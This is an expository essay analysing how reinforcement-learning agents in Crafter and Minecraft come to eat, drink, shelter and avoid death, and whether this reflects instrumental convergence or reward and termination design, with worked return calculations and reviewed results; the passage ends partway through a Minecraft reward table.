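# Hunger, health and death avoidance as learned self-preservation in Crafter and Minecraft

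## How agents learn from reward, and how the player lives and dies in Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter and Minecraft are survival games in which the player must stay alive while gathering materials and building tools in a randomly generated world. Minecraft is a commercial 3D game with many millions of players. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small 2D game similar to Minecraft, as a test of learning agents that needs little computing power. Researchers train agents in both games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An agent that learns from scratch begins by acting more or less at random. With enough practice, and without being programmed to do so, some agents drink before their water runs out, hunt for food, sleep where monsters cannot reach them and stay out of the lava.

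Self-maintenance here means eating, drinking, sleeping, sheltering and fleeing, whatever the reason for them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would share certain means to them, including survival. Self-maintenance in a survival game might be a small case of what that thesis predicts. It might also be a product of how people designed the game and its rewards. The explanation depends largely on details such as what earns reward, how fast the player starves, and what happens to the learning process when the player dies.

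### Reward, return and value

For example, a Crafter player at step 150 stands on grass, four cells west of a lake. It has not drunk since the start, so its water level is 2 out of 9. The agent is the program that controls the player. Its only input is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, which shows the terrain up to four cells to either side of the player and three cells up and down, with the player's levels and belongings underneath. A neural network turns that image into a probability for each of 17 actions (moving, interacting, sleeping, placing or making something), and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. This rule for choosing an action from an observation is called the policy.

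After every action, the game gives the agent a number called the reward. Suppose the agent picks "move right" three times and then "do", and the player drinks. The three moves earn 0 and the drink earns 1, because drinking is one of Crafter's 22 achievements, each of which gives +1 only the first time the player reaches it in an episode. An episode is one run of the game, from a fresh world until death or the time limit. Changes in health also add or subtract tenths of a point.

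The agent does not learn to chase the next reward alone. It learns to raise the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number just below 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets it to 0.997 for DreamerV3, an algorithm used on both games. With that setting, the drink three steps away is worth 0.991 when the player sets off. A reward's weight halves with every 231 steps of delay, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.05.

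Nobody can compute the return in advance, because it depends on what the world contains and what the agent will do. The agent therefore estimates it with a second network, the value function, which predicts the discounted future reward from the current state. For example, if play from the lakeside usually brings three more achievements, after 50, 100 and 200 steps, a good value function gives that state a value of 0.86 + 0.74 + 0.55, or about 2.15.

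The algorithm learns by comparing these predictions with what follows. It makes an action a little more likely in similar situations if the action leads to a higher return than the value function predicted, and a little less likely if the return is lower. It repeats this over many steps (Crafter's standard budget is one million). The algorithm has no rule about thirst, but the policy drifts towards drinking if drinking tends to come before higher returns than not drinking does.

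### Crafter's rules of life

The player has levels for health, food, water and energy, each of which starts at its maximum of 9. Food, water and energy are the needs, and they fall over time. According to Hafner, the player restores food by chasing cows or growing fruit, water by drinking from a lake, and energy by sleeping in places where monsters cannot attack.

The exact rates at which the needs fall are in the game's source code, which Hafner (2021) released with the paper. Each need has a hidden counter that goes up by one per step, and the need drops by one point when the counter passes a threshold. The threshold for food is 25, so the player loses a point of food every 26 steps. These rates all change when the player sleeps.

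| Level | Player awake | Player asleep | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −1 every 26 steps | −1 every 51 steps | a cow (+6), a ripe plant (+4) |
| Water | −1 every 21 steps | −1 every 41 steps | each drink (+1) |
| Energy | −1 every 31 steps | +1 every 11 steps | sleep |
| Health, no need empty | +1 every 26 steps | +1 every 13 steps | time |
| Health, any need empty | −1 every 16 steps | −1 every 31 steps | refilling the need |

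Health has a single counter of its own, so three empty needs drain it no faster than one, and one empty need is enough to stop all healing. (Empty energy does no harm while the player is asleep.) To keep its energy steady, a player has to sleep for about a quarter of its life. It also has to drink once every 21 waking steps. Food is less pressing because one cow provides enough for 156 waking steps, but cows wander at random and take three blows to kill with bare hands. Plants are a slower source of food, since a sapling takes more than 300 steps to ripen and any cow or monster beside it damages it in the meantime.

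Zombies live on grassland and usually head for the player once they are within eight cells, which is further than the player can see. A zombie's blow takes 2 health points and it can strike every sixth step, so a player who stands still beside one goes from full health to death in about 25 steps. If the player is asleep, the first blow takes 7 points and wakes the player, who is left with 2 points if they were at full health and has a few steps to react. Skeletons stay in the mountain tunnels, back away if the player gets close, and shoot arrows that take 2 points each.

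A full day and night last 300 steps, with the darkest moment at step 210. From about step 148 to step 272, noise covers part of the agent's image. More zombies appear as it gets darker, from none at the brightest point to up to three in each large enough patch of grass at the darkest. By night, a player that has been awake since the start of the episode is also getting low on energy. Hafner writes that the night is hard to survive without a shelter such as a cave.

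Lava is the simplest danger. It lies in the mountains, near the caves and ores that the harder achievements require. The player can walk onto it like any other ground, but doing so sets health to 0 at once.

### A player who does nothing

Suppose the agent picks the do-nothing action at every step and no monster appears. Water drops at steps 21, 42, 63 and so on, and reaches 0 at step 189. Health doesn't fall immediately, because its counter has been rising towards a recovery, even though the player is already at full health. The counter is at 5 after step 189 and must fall to −16 before the player loses a point, which takes 21 more steps. The player loses the first health point at step 210 and the other eight at intervals of 16 steps, dying at step 338. Food runs out at step 234 and energy at step 279, but neither makes the player die sooner.

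By the same arithmetic, looking after one need alone helps little. A player that drinks but never eats or sleeps dies at step 402. One that also eats but never sleeps reaches step 440.

An episode can last up to 10,000 steps, a little over 33 days and nights, but an idle player dies after 3.4% of that time. Hafner intended this, noting that a player could often survive by doing nothing in many earlier test environments, whereas Crafter puts it under constant pressure. The pressure also affects learning, since an agent whose player lived for 338 steps every time would die nearly 3,000 times in the standard training run of a million steps. This is one reason to read self-maintenance in Crafter as a product of design, since Hafner chose a world in which an agent that fails to learn it makes almost no progress.

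Human play gives an idea of what it takes to survive for a long time. Hafner recorded 100 games by five people who had read the instructions and practised for several hours. In one game, which lasted 2,777 steps, the player drank 141 times, ate eleven cows and six plants, killed seven zombies and four skeletons, and slept until fully rested eight times. Another game ended after 162 steps. Food, water and energy cannot run out that early, so a monster or lava must have killed the player.

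### Death and the time limit

An episode of Crafter can end because the player's health reaches 0 or because the game reaches 10,000 steps, and the agent should learn different things from the two endings. No reward can follow a death, so the value of what comes after it is exactly zero. At the step limit the player is still alive and would have kept earning reward if the game had continued, so the value of what comes after should not be treated as zero. It is best to use "termination" only for death and to call the step limit a cut-off.

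In the mathematics the difference comes down to one factor. A value function learns by moving its prediction for each state towards a target, which in its simplest form is

target = r + γ · c · V(next state)

where r is the reward just received, V is the value function's own estimate for the state that follows, and c is a flag that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if the player has died. At death everything to the right of the plus sign vanishes. Go back to the player by the lake, with three achievements ahead of it and a value of 2.15. If it is going to die 60 steps from now, only the first achievement counts, and the value is 0.86. The game has not fined the player for dying; Hafner states that there is no negative reward for death beyond the penalty for lost health points. The rest of the drop comes from two rewards that will now never arrive. Over many episodes the value function learns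 to predict this drop earlier and earlier, from signs such as a low water level, and the policy learns from the value function.

In Hafner's code, a signal called "done" is true at both endings, while a second signal called "discount" is 0 after a death and 1 at the time limit. An algorithm that reads only "done" treats running out of time as dying. This hardly matters in Crafter, since so few players survive to step 10,000. Craftax, a remake of Crafter, sets the discount to 0 at both endings, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many copies of a game in parallel.

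DreamerV3 learns to predict the flag. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from an action, and improves its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps. For each imagined step, the world model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a death that occurs only in simulation, provided the world model has trained on enough real deaths to predict it.

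### Hunger and death in Minecraft

Minecraft's player has a health bar and a hunger bar, each of 20 points. Hunger depends more on effort than on time. Sprinting, jumping, fighting and healing use up food, but standing still uses almost none, so the idle player who lasts 338 steps in Crafter would not starve in Minecraft. A well-fed player regains health, and a player with an empty hunger bar loses it. Whether starvation can kill depends on the difficulty setting, and on normal difficulty the health loss stops just short of death. The game has no thirst unless a modification such as Modrinth's *HungerAndThirst* is installed. Zombies, skeletons and other monsters come out at night and live in dark caves all day, and there is lava deep underground. A player who dies normally drops everything it was carrying and comes back to life at its starting point, so death in ordinary Minecraft ends an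 episode only if the researchers decide that it should.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, began with imitation. They recorded the keypresses of paid players for about 2,000 hours, trained a network to infer keypresses from video, and used it to label some 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. Then they trained a policy to copy the people in those videos. That policy hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and killed the zombies that appeared at night before it received any reward.

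Reinforcement learning came afterwards, in about 1.3 million episodes of ten minutes each. The agent received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with more for the later items. The main text of the paper describes rewards for items and none for health; the exact amounts are in an appendix. It lists dying, along with dropping and destroying items, as a way to lose progress. Baker and colleagues also penalised the policy for straying from the one trained by imitation, because without the penalty it forgot skills it would need later. This makes it hard to tell from VPT how self-maintenance arises. If one of its agents eats, the habit may have come from the people it copied, and the penalty keeps the agent close to their habits whether or not eating increases its reward. Ten minutes is about as long as daylight lasts in a new Minecraft world, so most of these episodes would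 have ended before the first night.

DreamerV3 learned Minecraft with no human examples, which makes it the cleaner case of learning from reward. Hafner and colleagues ended each episode when the player died or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes of play. The agent earned +1 for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to a diamond. It also received much smaller penalties for losing health and rewards for regaining it. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, which copied the set-up in 2024, lists all twelve milestones. Every agent Hafner and colleagues trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps.

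Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so a discount factor of 0.997 halves the weight of a reward about every 12 seconds, and a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full value. Starvation ten minutes from now therefore has almost no effect on the return. If an agent with this discount factor learns to eat, it must be because eating helps much sooner, for instance by letting wounds heal before the next fight.

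The successor system, Dreamer 4, learned from a fixed collection of recorded play and never interacted with the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports testing it in 60-minute episodes that start with an empty inventory. Baker and colleagues had tested their imitating policy in episodes of the same length.

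## What the game pays for directly, and what matters only because death ends the episode

Crafter's reward depends on two things, new achievements and changes in health. In Hafner's code, the reward for one step is

reward = (health now − health one step ago) / 10 + (1 if the player has just unlocked a new achievement, otherwise 0)

The formula has no term for staying alive and no term for dying, so most self-maintenance earns nothing at the moment it happens.

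| Event | Reward at that step |
|---|---|
| First drink, first cow, first ripe plant, first waking | +1 each |
| Every later drink, cow, plant or waking | 0 |
| Losing a health point | −0.1 |
| Regaining a health point | +0.1 |
| Surviving a step | 0 |
| Dying | 0, apart from the health points lost |

Four of the 22 achievements concern food, water or sleep, and the reward for them has little to do with need. A player gets +1 for its first drink even if its water is full, and 0 for later drinks even if it is about to die of thirst. Waking earns a reward only if the player's energy is full, so a zombie that interrupts the sleep prevents the reward. Energy first drops at step 31 and a 12-step nap restores it, so a player can earn this reward before step 50 and then has no direct reason to sleep again. In the 2,777-step human game mentioned earlier, the player drank, ate and woke fully rested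 166 times in all, and four of those acts unlocked an achievement.

Health contributes little to the total reward. Each health point lost or regained changes the reward by 0.1. A player starts with 9 points and dies at 0, so health contributes −0.9 to the undiscounted total of any episode that ends in death, whatever the player lost and regained on the way. The 2,777-step game earned 21.1, which is 22 achievements minus 0.9. The timing of health changes matters only through discounting. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, point out that losing a health point and regaining it later is a small net loss, because the later 0.1 is discounted more.

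The health term is small, but it directly rewards agents for looking after themselves. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) kept it when they adapted Crafter for several players in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, and they write that its purpose is to encourage agents to preserve their health. This supports the view that self-maintenance in Crafter is a product of design, but it leaves open how much of the behaviour this reward and the four achievements can explain.

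### The second drink

Suppose a player has already had its first drink and is beside the lake again with its water running low. Drinking now earns no achievement. It has instrumental value, which means that it is worth having only because it leads to something else of value. (Something with final value is worth having for its own sake.) A rough formula for what a drink adds to the return is

value of a drink = direct pay + (p₁ − p₀) · V

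Here p₁ is the player's probability of surviving if it drinks, p₀ is its probability of surviving if it doesn't, and V is the value of the rest of the episode if it survives. The direct reward is 1 for the first drink and 0 for later ones, plus a few tenths of a point if the drink prevents some health loss.

To put numbers in, let the player have five achievements ahead of it, 50 steps apart, and let the discount factor be 0.99, which is what Naderi and colleagues used. Then

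V = 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁵⁰ + 0.99²⁰⁰ + 0.99²⁵⁰ = 0.61 + 0.37 + 0.22 + 0.13 + 0.08 = 1.41

If the second drink raises the player's chance of survival from 60% to 90%, it is worth 0.3 × 1.41, or 0.42. The first drink would have been worth 1.42 in the same situation. If only one achievement remains, 50 steps away, the second drink is worth 0.18. If none remains, it is worth only the health it saves. The player is equally thirsty in all these cases, but the amount of future reward it would lose by dying differs.

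The formula leaves out the time the trip takes. If the lake is ten steps away, going there and back delays every later achievement by 20 steps and multiplies V by 0.82. The drink is then worth about 0.19 instead of 0.42. With these survival odds, a detour of more than 40 steps isn't worth making. At a discount factor of 0.997, the limit is about 135 steps.

An agent may keep drinking without having learned what water is good for. The image it receives shows the player's levels and belongings, but not which achievements are already unlocked. An agent without memory therefore can only guess whether the next drink is the first, for instance from how many tools the player is carrying. Some later drinks could be a side effect of the reward for the first one, because the policy learned "drink when facing water" and applies it every time.

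This side effect gets weaker the more often the player drinks in an episode. Early in training, an episode might contain two drinks, so the reward averages 0.5 per drink. In the human game with 141 drinks, it averages 0.007. So I expect the side effect to matter while the agent is still learning and to fade as it gets better at surviving, unless the habit is fixed by then. An agent that can remember its first drink should not have this problem.

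### What a death costs

V is also the future reward a player loses by dying, which is 1.41 with five achievements ahead. The health penalty is smaller. It reaches its maximum of 0.9 only when the player loses all nine health points at once, as when it walks into lava at full health. Thirst takes the points one at a time, so when the water runs out, the discounted penalty for all nine losses is only 0.42, because most of them are far away. For a player with plenty left to do, most of the loss from dying is therefore lost future reward.

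As achievements run out, an agent loses less future reward by dying, so the direct penalty matters more. A single achievement 50 steps away is worth 0.61, which is less than the lava penalty. Craftax-Classic, the remake of Crafter that Naderi and colleagues used, has no lava penalty, so an agent with nothing left to gain has little reason to avoid lava. Their agent often walked into it.

The same trade-off can also make agents too careful. The full version of Craftax adds dungeons, and *Craftax* (2024) reports that a flat +1 per achievement did not give agents enough reason to explore them. Monsters usually killed the player soon after it went down, so the agents learned to stay away. The designers then made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8. If a descent is certain to earn one achievement but then kills the player four times out of five, and death forfeits 1.41 in reward, the expected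 loss is 1.13, which is more than a reward of 1 but much less than a reward of 3. The agents avoided danger when the expected loss exceeded the reward, as they should if survival has instrumental value.

Termination sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, which is bad for the agent only if continuing would be worth more than zero. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that an agent whose rewards are negative will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. Crafter would have the same problem if every step carried a penalty of 0.02. Reaching the first achievement, 50 steps away, would bring 0.79 in discounted penalties and a discounted reward of 0.61, and later achievements would be no more worthwhile. Leaving aside the health penalty, the best policy would be to die at once, even though the hunger, the monsters and the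 rule that death ends the episode would be unchanged.

Other designers have rewarded survival itself. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) describes a fighting game with separately adjustable rewards for each step alive, each step dead, dying and killing. The most competitive version sets these to +1, −1, −100 and +100 respectively. At a discount factor of 0.99, +1 per step for an endless life is worth 100, so that reward alone is reason enough for an agent to stay alive. Crafter has none of these rewards, except the one-off achievements for killing the first zombie and the first skeleton.

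*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) went further and made the reward the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next step. In its small test world, the agent has a battery that is safest at 60%. The reward is 0 at that level and −1.6 at 20%, so every meal that brings a low battery closer to 60% improves the reward, no matter how many times the agent has eaten before. Crafter is a better place to look for the instrumental value of eating because much less of its reward depends directly on eating.

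### How far ahead the agent looks

With a discount factor of 0.99, a death from thirst at step 338 has 3% of its full weight in the return calculated from the start of the episode. With 0.997, the discount factor in DreamerV3, it has 36%.

For example, imagine a player that could unlock all 22 achievements at a rate of one every 50 steps. If it never drinks, it dies after unlocking six. At a discount factor of 0.997, the other sixteen are worth 2.28 at the start of the episode, or 38% of the return from all 22. At 0.99 they are worth only 0.08, or about 5%, so the agent has almost no incentive at step 0 to avoid dying of thirst.

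This doesn't stop the agent from learning to drink, because it chooses again at every step and the loss grows as death gets closer. By step 300, the player has three health points left and the sixteen achievements are worth 1.53. The agent now has a strong reason to drink, which may be all the foresight it needs if water is in view, but is too late if the nearest lake is 60 steps away.

A short horizon should therefore do the most harm to preparation, such as staying near water, planting a sapling that takes 300 steps to ripen or building a shelter before dark. The health penalty helps a little, because the agent loses its first health point at step 210, which is 128 steps before death, and can learn from that loss.

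### Avoiding death without payment or termination

In the cases so far, death has been bad because the agent loses health points or because the episode ends. Agents can also learn to avoid death when it has neither effect.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agent's only reward was the error of a network that tried to predict the result of each action, so the agent earned more in situations the network could not yet predict. The researchers also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the aim of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 per step alive is enough to produce a high score.

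With the signal gone, death is an ordinary event that takes the player back to the start. In the notation of the previous section, the flag c is always 1, and the target after a death is

target = r + γ · V(start)

An agent that dies now loses the difference between the value of carrying on and the value of starting again. The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that the agents had seen the start of a game most often, so they could predict it well and got little reward there. In Breakout, losing the last life also replaces a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall.

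The explanation fits, but their experiment does not isolate it, since every game had a familiar beginning. Crafter would be a useful test because, as Hafner stresses, each episode has a new world. The opening would still be somewhat familiar, since the player starts on grass with nothing, but starting again should be less boring than in Breakout, so a curious agent should have less reason to avoid death.

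Some studies have put curious agents into this setting, but none settles the point. Hafner trained two kinds without any reward from the game. They scored 2.1% and 2.0% on Crafter's overall measure of success across the achievements, compared with 1.6% for random actions, so they had hardly learned to play. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than three earlier exploration methods. That shows it could find things to do without task reward, but a count of achievements doesn't show whether it kept itself alive afterwards. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people and agents in a modified Crafter where neither were told about the achievements. Players who died lost everything in their inventory, including their tools, and restarted in a new random world.

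Agents can also learn to survive from recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings of a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot meant to move forward without falling. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. None of these rewards gives the agent a reason to stay upright, but the agents kept the hopper from falling for longer than a policy that copied the recordings.

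Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. The first is pessimism. An algorithm that learns only from recordings can't try things out, so designers usually make it assume the worst about anything the recordings don't cover. The second is that the recordings often stop when something goes wrong, such as a fall. There is no data on what happens after the fall, so a pessimistic agent avoids falling.

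A small grid containing a key and some lava illustrates this. Recordings in which the agent touched the lava stopped early, while those in which it reached the key ran longest. The algorithm subtracted a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times an action appeared in the data, so a move recorded 100 times received a tenth of the penalty of a move recorded once. It also assigned the lowest possible return to recordings that stopped early. With all three sets of false rewards, it learned the same policy, which avoided the lava and reached the key, while an agent that copied the recordings failed.

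"Survival" in this work means staying within situations that the recordings cover. This matches staying alive only if the recordings are of the right kind, and Li and colleagues warn that data with the opposite bias would mislead agents. They also say that agents that learn by acting in the world, as most Crafter agents do, don't have this tendency. It could matter more for systems such as Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. If such a system avoids lava, the recordings might be part of the reason.

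### Four altered versions of Crafter

In ordinary Crafter, the rewards, hunger and the end of the episode at death all push the agent toward staying alive. To find out how much each contributes, researchers could remove them one at a time, train new agents and count how often each agent drinks after its first drink. No study seems to have run this full set of experiments, so the predictions here are a thought experiment.

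| Change to the game | What it removes | What it would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No health reward | the ±0.1 payments | whether the loss of future achievements is enough to sustain drinking |
| No achievements for drinking, eating or waking | the four +1 payments | whether agents learn to use water without a payment for the first drink |
| Respawning on the spot | the end of the episode at death | how much self-maintenance depends on termination |
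| No hunger, thirst or tiredness | the link between the needs and health | whether agents drink because they need to or out of habit |

Without the health reward, the agent should keep drinking as long as it has achievements left to unlock, since death still forfeits 1.41 in reward in the example above. Learning might take longer because the agent would no longer get the early negative reward at step 210. If the agent stopped drinking repeatedly, the health reward must have been the main reason for the behavior, and the instrumental reading of Crafter would be doubtful.

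Removing the four achievements would remove the side effect of the first drink. An agent that still learned to drink could only have learned it from the delayed consequences, such as a drink at step 180 preventing a health loss at step 210. DreamerV3's reward in Minecraft already has this form, because none of its twelve milestones is for eating. But hunger is a much weaker pressure in Minecraft, so it is a poor substitute for the experiment.

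The player would have to respawn in the same cell with the same belongings, or it would still lose time and tools by dying. The health reward would also have to be removed. Otherwise the player would lose 0.9 by dying and get 0.9 back one step later when its health returned to full, for a net loss of 0.009. Respawning must not refill food and water either, or dying would be the easiest way to restore them. Under these conditions, repeated drinking should nearly vanish. Any that remained would need another explanation, such as habit.

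If the agent's need levels never fell, it should drink once for the +1 and never again, but still run from zombies and avoid lava. If it kept drinking, that would suggest the habit had little to do with thirst.

Naderi and colleagues tested a change in the opposite direction by training one agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. The agent stopped walking into lava and became better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. This confirms that the penalty for dying affects what agents do. It can't show how much of their ordinary caution comes from death ending the episode, because the experiment added a new penalty to the existing rewards.

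## What trained agents do about food, water, sleep and danger

Hafner published the first measurements of self-maintenance in Crafter when the game was released in 2021. Hafner trained several agents for a million steps each and measured the share of episodes in which they unlocked each achievement at least once. An agent that chose its actions at random served as a control. The results cover all of training, including the early episodes before the agents had learned much, so they understate what the agents could do by the end.

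Three of the agents learned from the game's reward. Rainbow estimates the return from each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts its policy directly after each batch of play. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, practises inside a learned world model. RND and Plan2Explore, the two curious agents mentioned earlier, received no reward from the game. The human column comes from the 100 games that Hafner recorded.

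| Share of episodes (%) | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drank | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Ate a cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 89 |
| Ate a ripe plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Woke up rested | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 73 |
| Killed a zombie | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 2.0 | 53.1 | 84 |

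Drinking became more common with training, rising from 9.3% of episodes for a random player to 80.0% for DreamerV2. The relative gain for eating cows was larger, from 0.4% to 17.1%, because a random player seldom lands three blows on an animal that keeps moving. Human players were far better at hunting than any agent.

The random agent woke up rested in 93.6% of its episodes, slightly more often than any trained agent and much more often than the human experts. It can do this by chance because sleeping is one of only 17 actions and a short nap early in the episode is enough. A high score for waking is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned anything about tiredness. RND woke up rested in only 7.8% of episodes, possibly because a sleeping player sees little that is new.

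Both curious agents drank in about half of their episodes, more often than PPO, although they weren't rewarded for drinking. Plan2Explore ate a cow in 0.7% of episodes and the random agent in 0.4%. These numbers are too small to support Hafner's claim that Plan2Explore looked for food and fought monsters more often than the random agent in order to survive longer. In 2025, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* found that agents with a reward tailored to the game beat curious agents on most measures of exploration.

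All these rates measure only whether something happened at least once, so a player that drank once and died of thirst around step 360 would count as a success for drinking. To tell whether an agent keeps itself alive, we also need to know how long it lives. Hafner's appendices chart each agent's achievement counts over training, but he does not report how long the players lived.

### Shelters and farms

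Hafner also trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps and watched what it did. At night it hid from zombies in caves, some of which it dug itself, closing the entrances with stones. It dodged arrows or blocked them with stones, and dug through walls to surprise skeletons from the side. Sometimes it planted many saplings together, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit.

The shelters are the more interesting case for self-preservation because no achievement rewards closing off a cave. Placing a stone earns +1 only the first time, so the stone that seals the doorway usually earns nothing. But it prevents zombie attacks during the night, so the player loses fewer health points and has a better chance at later achievements.

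Hafner interprets the plantations as a way to secure a steady food supply. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the agent plants ten saplings to get the single achievement for eating a ripe plant, since saplings ripen slowly and are easily damaged. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to count how often the agent went back for a second and third meal.

These observations are qualitative. Hafner does not report how many shelters or farms the agent built, or compare how long it lived with and without them. The observations show that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour in Crafter, but not how common it is.

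### Much longer training

Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, 100,000 times Hafner's budget. The agent received the contents of each visible cell as data, so it didn't have to learn to read an image. Its success rates show when each skill appeared.

| Share of episodes (%) | 10⁵ steps | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
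| Drank | 7.0 | 25.1 | 60.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Ate a cow | 0.0 | 9.5 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Ate a ripe plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Woke up rested | 90.9 | 91.9 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Killed a zombie | 0.0 | 7.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Collected a diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Average life in steps (estimate) | – | 150 | 300 | 430 | 540 | 1,110 | 1,820 |

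After a million steps, the agent performed about as well as Hafner's PPO. By ten million, it hunted cows and killed zombies in over 90% of episodes, and by a billion, it drank water in 95%. Only eating a ripe plant and collecting a diamond remained difficult. The rate of waking up barely changed, as expected, since random play also achieves it.

The last row is inferred from the other figures. Each column describes the episodes that finished during one batch of 65,536 steps, and the number of episodes can be worked out from the percentages. In the final column, 52.8% is 19 out of 36 and 97.2% is 35 out of 36. Dividing 65,536 steps by 36 deaths gives an average life of about 1,820 steps. The same method gives 1,110 steps for the column before it. Naderi and colleagues' separate recording of 10,000 episodes from that stage gives an average of 944, so the estimate is roughly right. The last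 two columns cover only 59 and 36 episodes, all from a single training run.

After a million training steps, the agent died sooner than the idle player from the first section, who lasts 338 steps if no monster comes. It had learned to walk around and gather things, which put it in danger, before it learned to look after itself.

In the recording of 10,000 episodes, half the players lived for more than 632 steps. A player has to drink about ten times to live that long, so agents trained on Crafter's ordinary reward do keep drinking, even though only the first drink earns an achievement. Lava eventually killed them more often than thirst did.

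Agents can live much longer than this. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained two agents that had memory, each for 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, and added a penalty of 10 for dying. One agent also earned small rewards for gathering materials. Across 20,000 recorded episodes, the agents lived 7,887 steps on average, and 69% of episodes reached the 10,000-step time limit. When their energy was low, the agents built shelters on water, where zombies do not appear, and slept there. They also blocked arrows with stones, much as DreamerV2 did four years earlier. Park and colleagues give examples of these behaviours but do not count them.

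The reported results can be used to calculate that the agents slept for about 23% of all steps, close to the quarter that a player needs to keep its energy steady. This is much better evidence of learning than the success rate for waking up.

Park and colleagues then trained networks to copy recorded play. A network that copied an agent given a large penalty for dying lived for 7,191 steps on average. One that copied an agent trained on the standard reward lived for 324, because that agent ended its episodes early once it had run out of achievements. Even with the penalty, the first agent was slow to learn to survive. A network that copied it after 500 million steps of training lived for only 436 steps, and one that copied it after a billion lived for 5,527.

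Staying alive helps an agent reach other goals in this game, whether or not the agent has learned to act on that. Park and colleagues found that agents with the penalty, which lived longer, also scored higher on achievements because they were still alive when a crop ripened or a diamond came into view. *SCALAR* (2026) reports that most of the methods it compared collected a diamond in only 35–40% of Craftax-Classic episodes, although every map contains one, because the search takes longer than the player usually lives.

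### Agents that earn reward for being well fed

Some researchers put the needs directly into the reward. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a foraging game called ForageWorld on top of Craftax. Cows appear at fixed places and run out, so the player has to leave and come back later, and predators hunt near the food. The reward for each step is

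reward = 0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(water) + s(energy))

where s is +1 if the level is above 5, −1 if it is below 5 and 0 if it is exactly 5. A player with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and one with all four below loses 0.3.

Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, drank once every 29 and slept for 26% of the time, usually in corners, where predators were less likely to reach them. They explored each new map in widening loops, then went back to the food patches they had found. They favoured patches where they had seen many cows and avoided those where they had met many predators. This requires memory, and agents without it did much worse.

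Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 rounds of learning, they abruptly began to travel further, make tools and balance trips for food against trips for water. Their defence against predators improved only gradually after that.

*CODE-SHARP* (2026) uses a more specific reward in Craftax. One of its skills gives +1 for sleeping to full energy, but only if the player has already eaten and drunk its fill and no zombie or skeleton is nearby. The agent's apparent prudence is therefore built into the reward conditions, as is much of what agents do in ForageWorld. Such systems show what skilled self-maintenance looks like, but they don't help determine whether it would arise as a means to something else.

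### Minecraft agents rewarded for surviving and for collecting

A small team in the winter 2024 cohort of an AI research programme investigated that question in Minecraft. The team took a VPT-derived policy already trained to get a diamond pickaxe and trained it further with new rewards. One experiment rewarded exploration and survival.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | +0.0002 |
| Entering an unexplored 4 × 4 block area | +2 |
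| Discovering a new biome (a type of landscape) | +100 |
| Each point of damage taken | −2 |
| Dying | −300 |

The reward for staying alive is very small. A full Minecraft day and night lasts 24,000 steps and adds only 4.8, less than the reward for three new areas. The penalty for dying matters much more, because it cancels the reward for three new biomes or 150 new areas. The team also started 70% of the episodes at night to give the agent enough practice in the dark.

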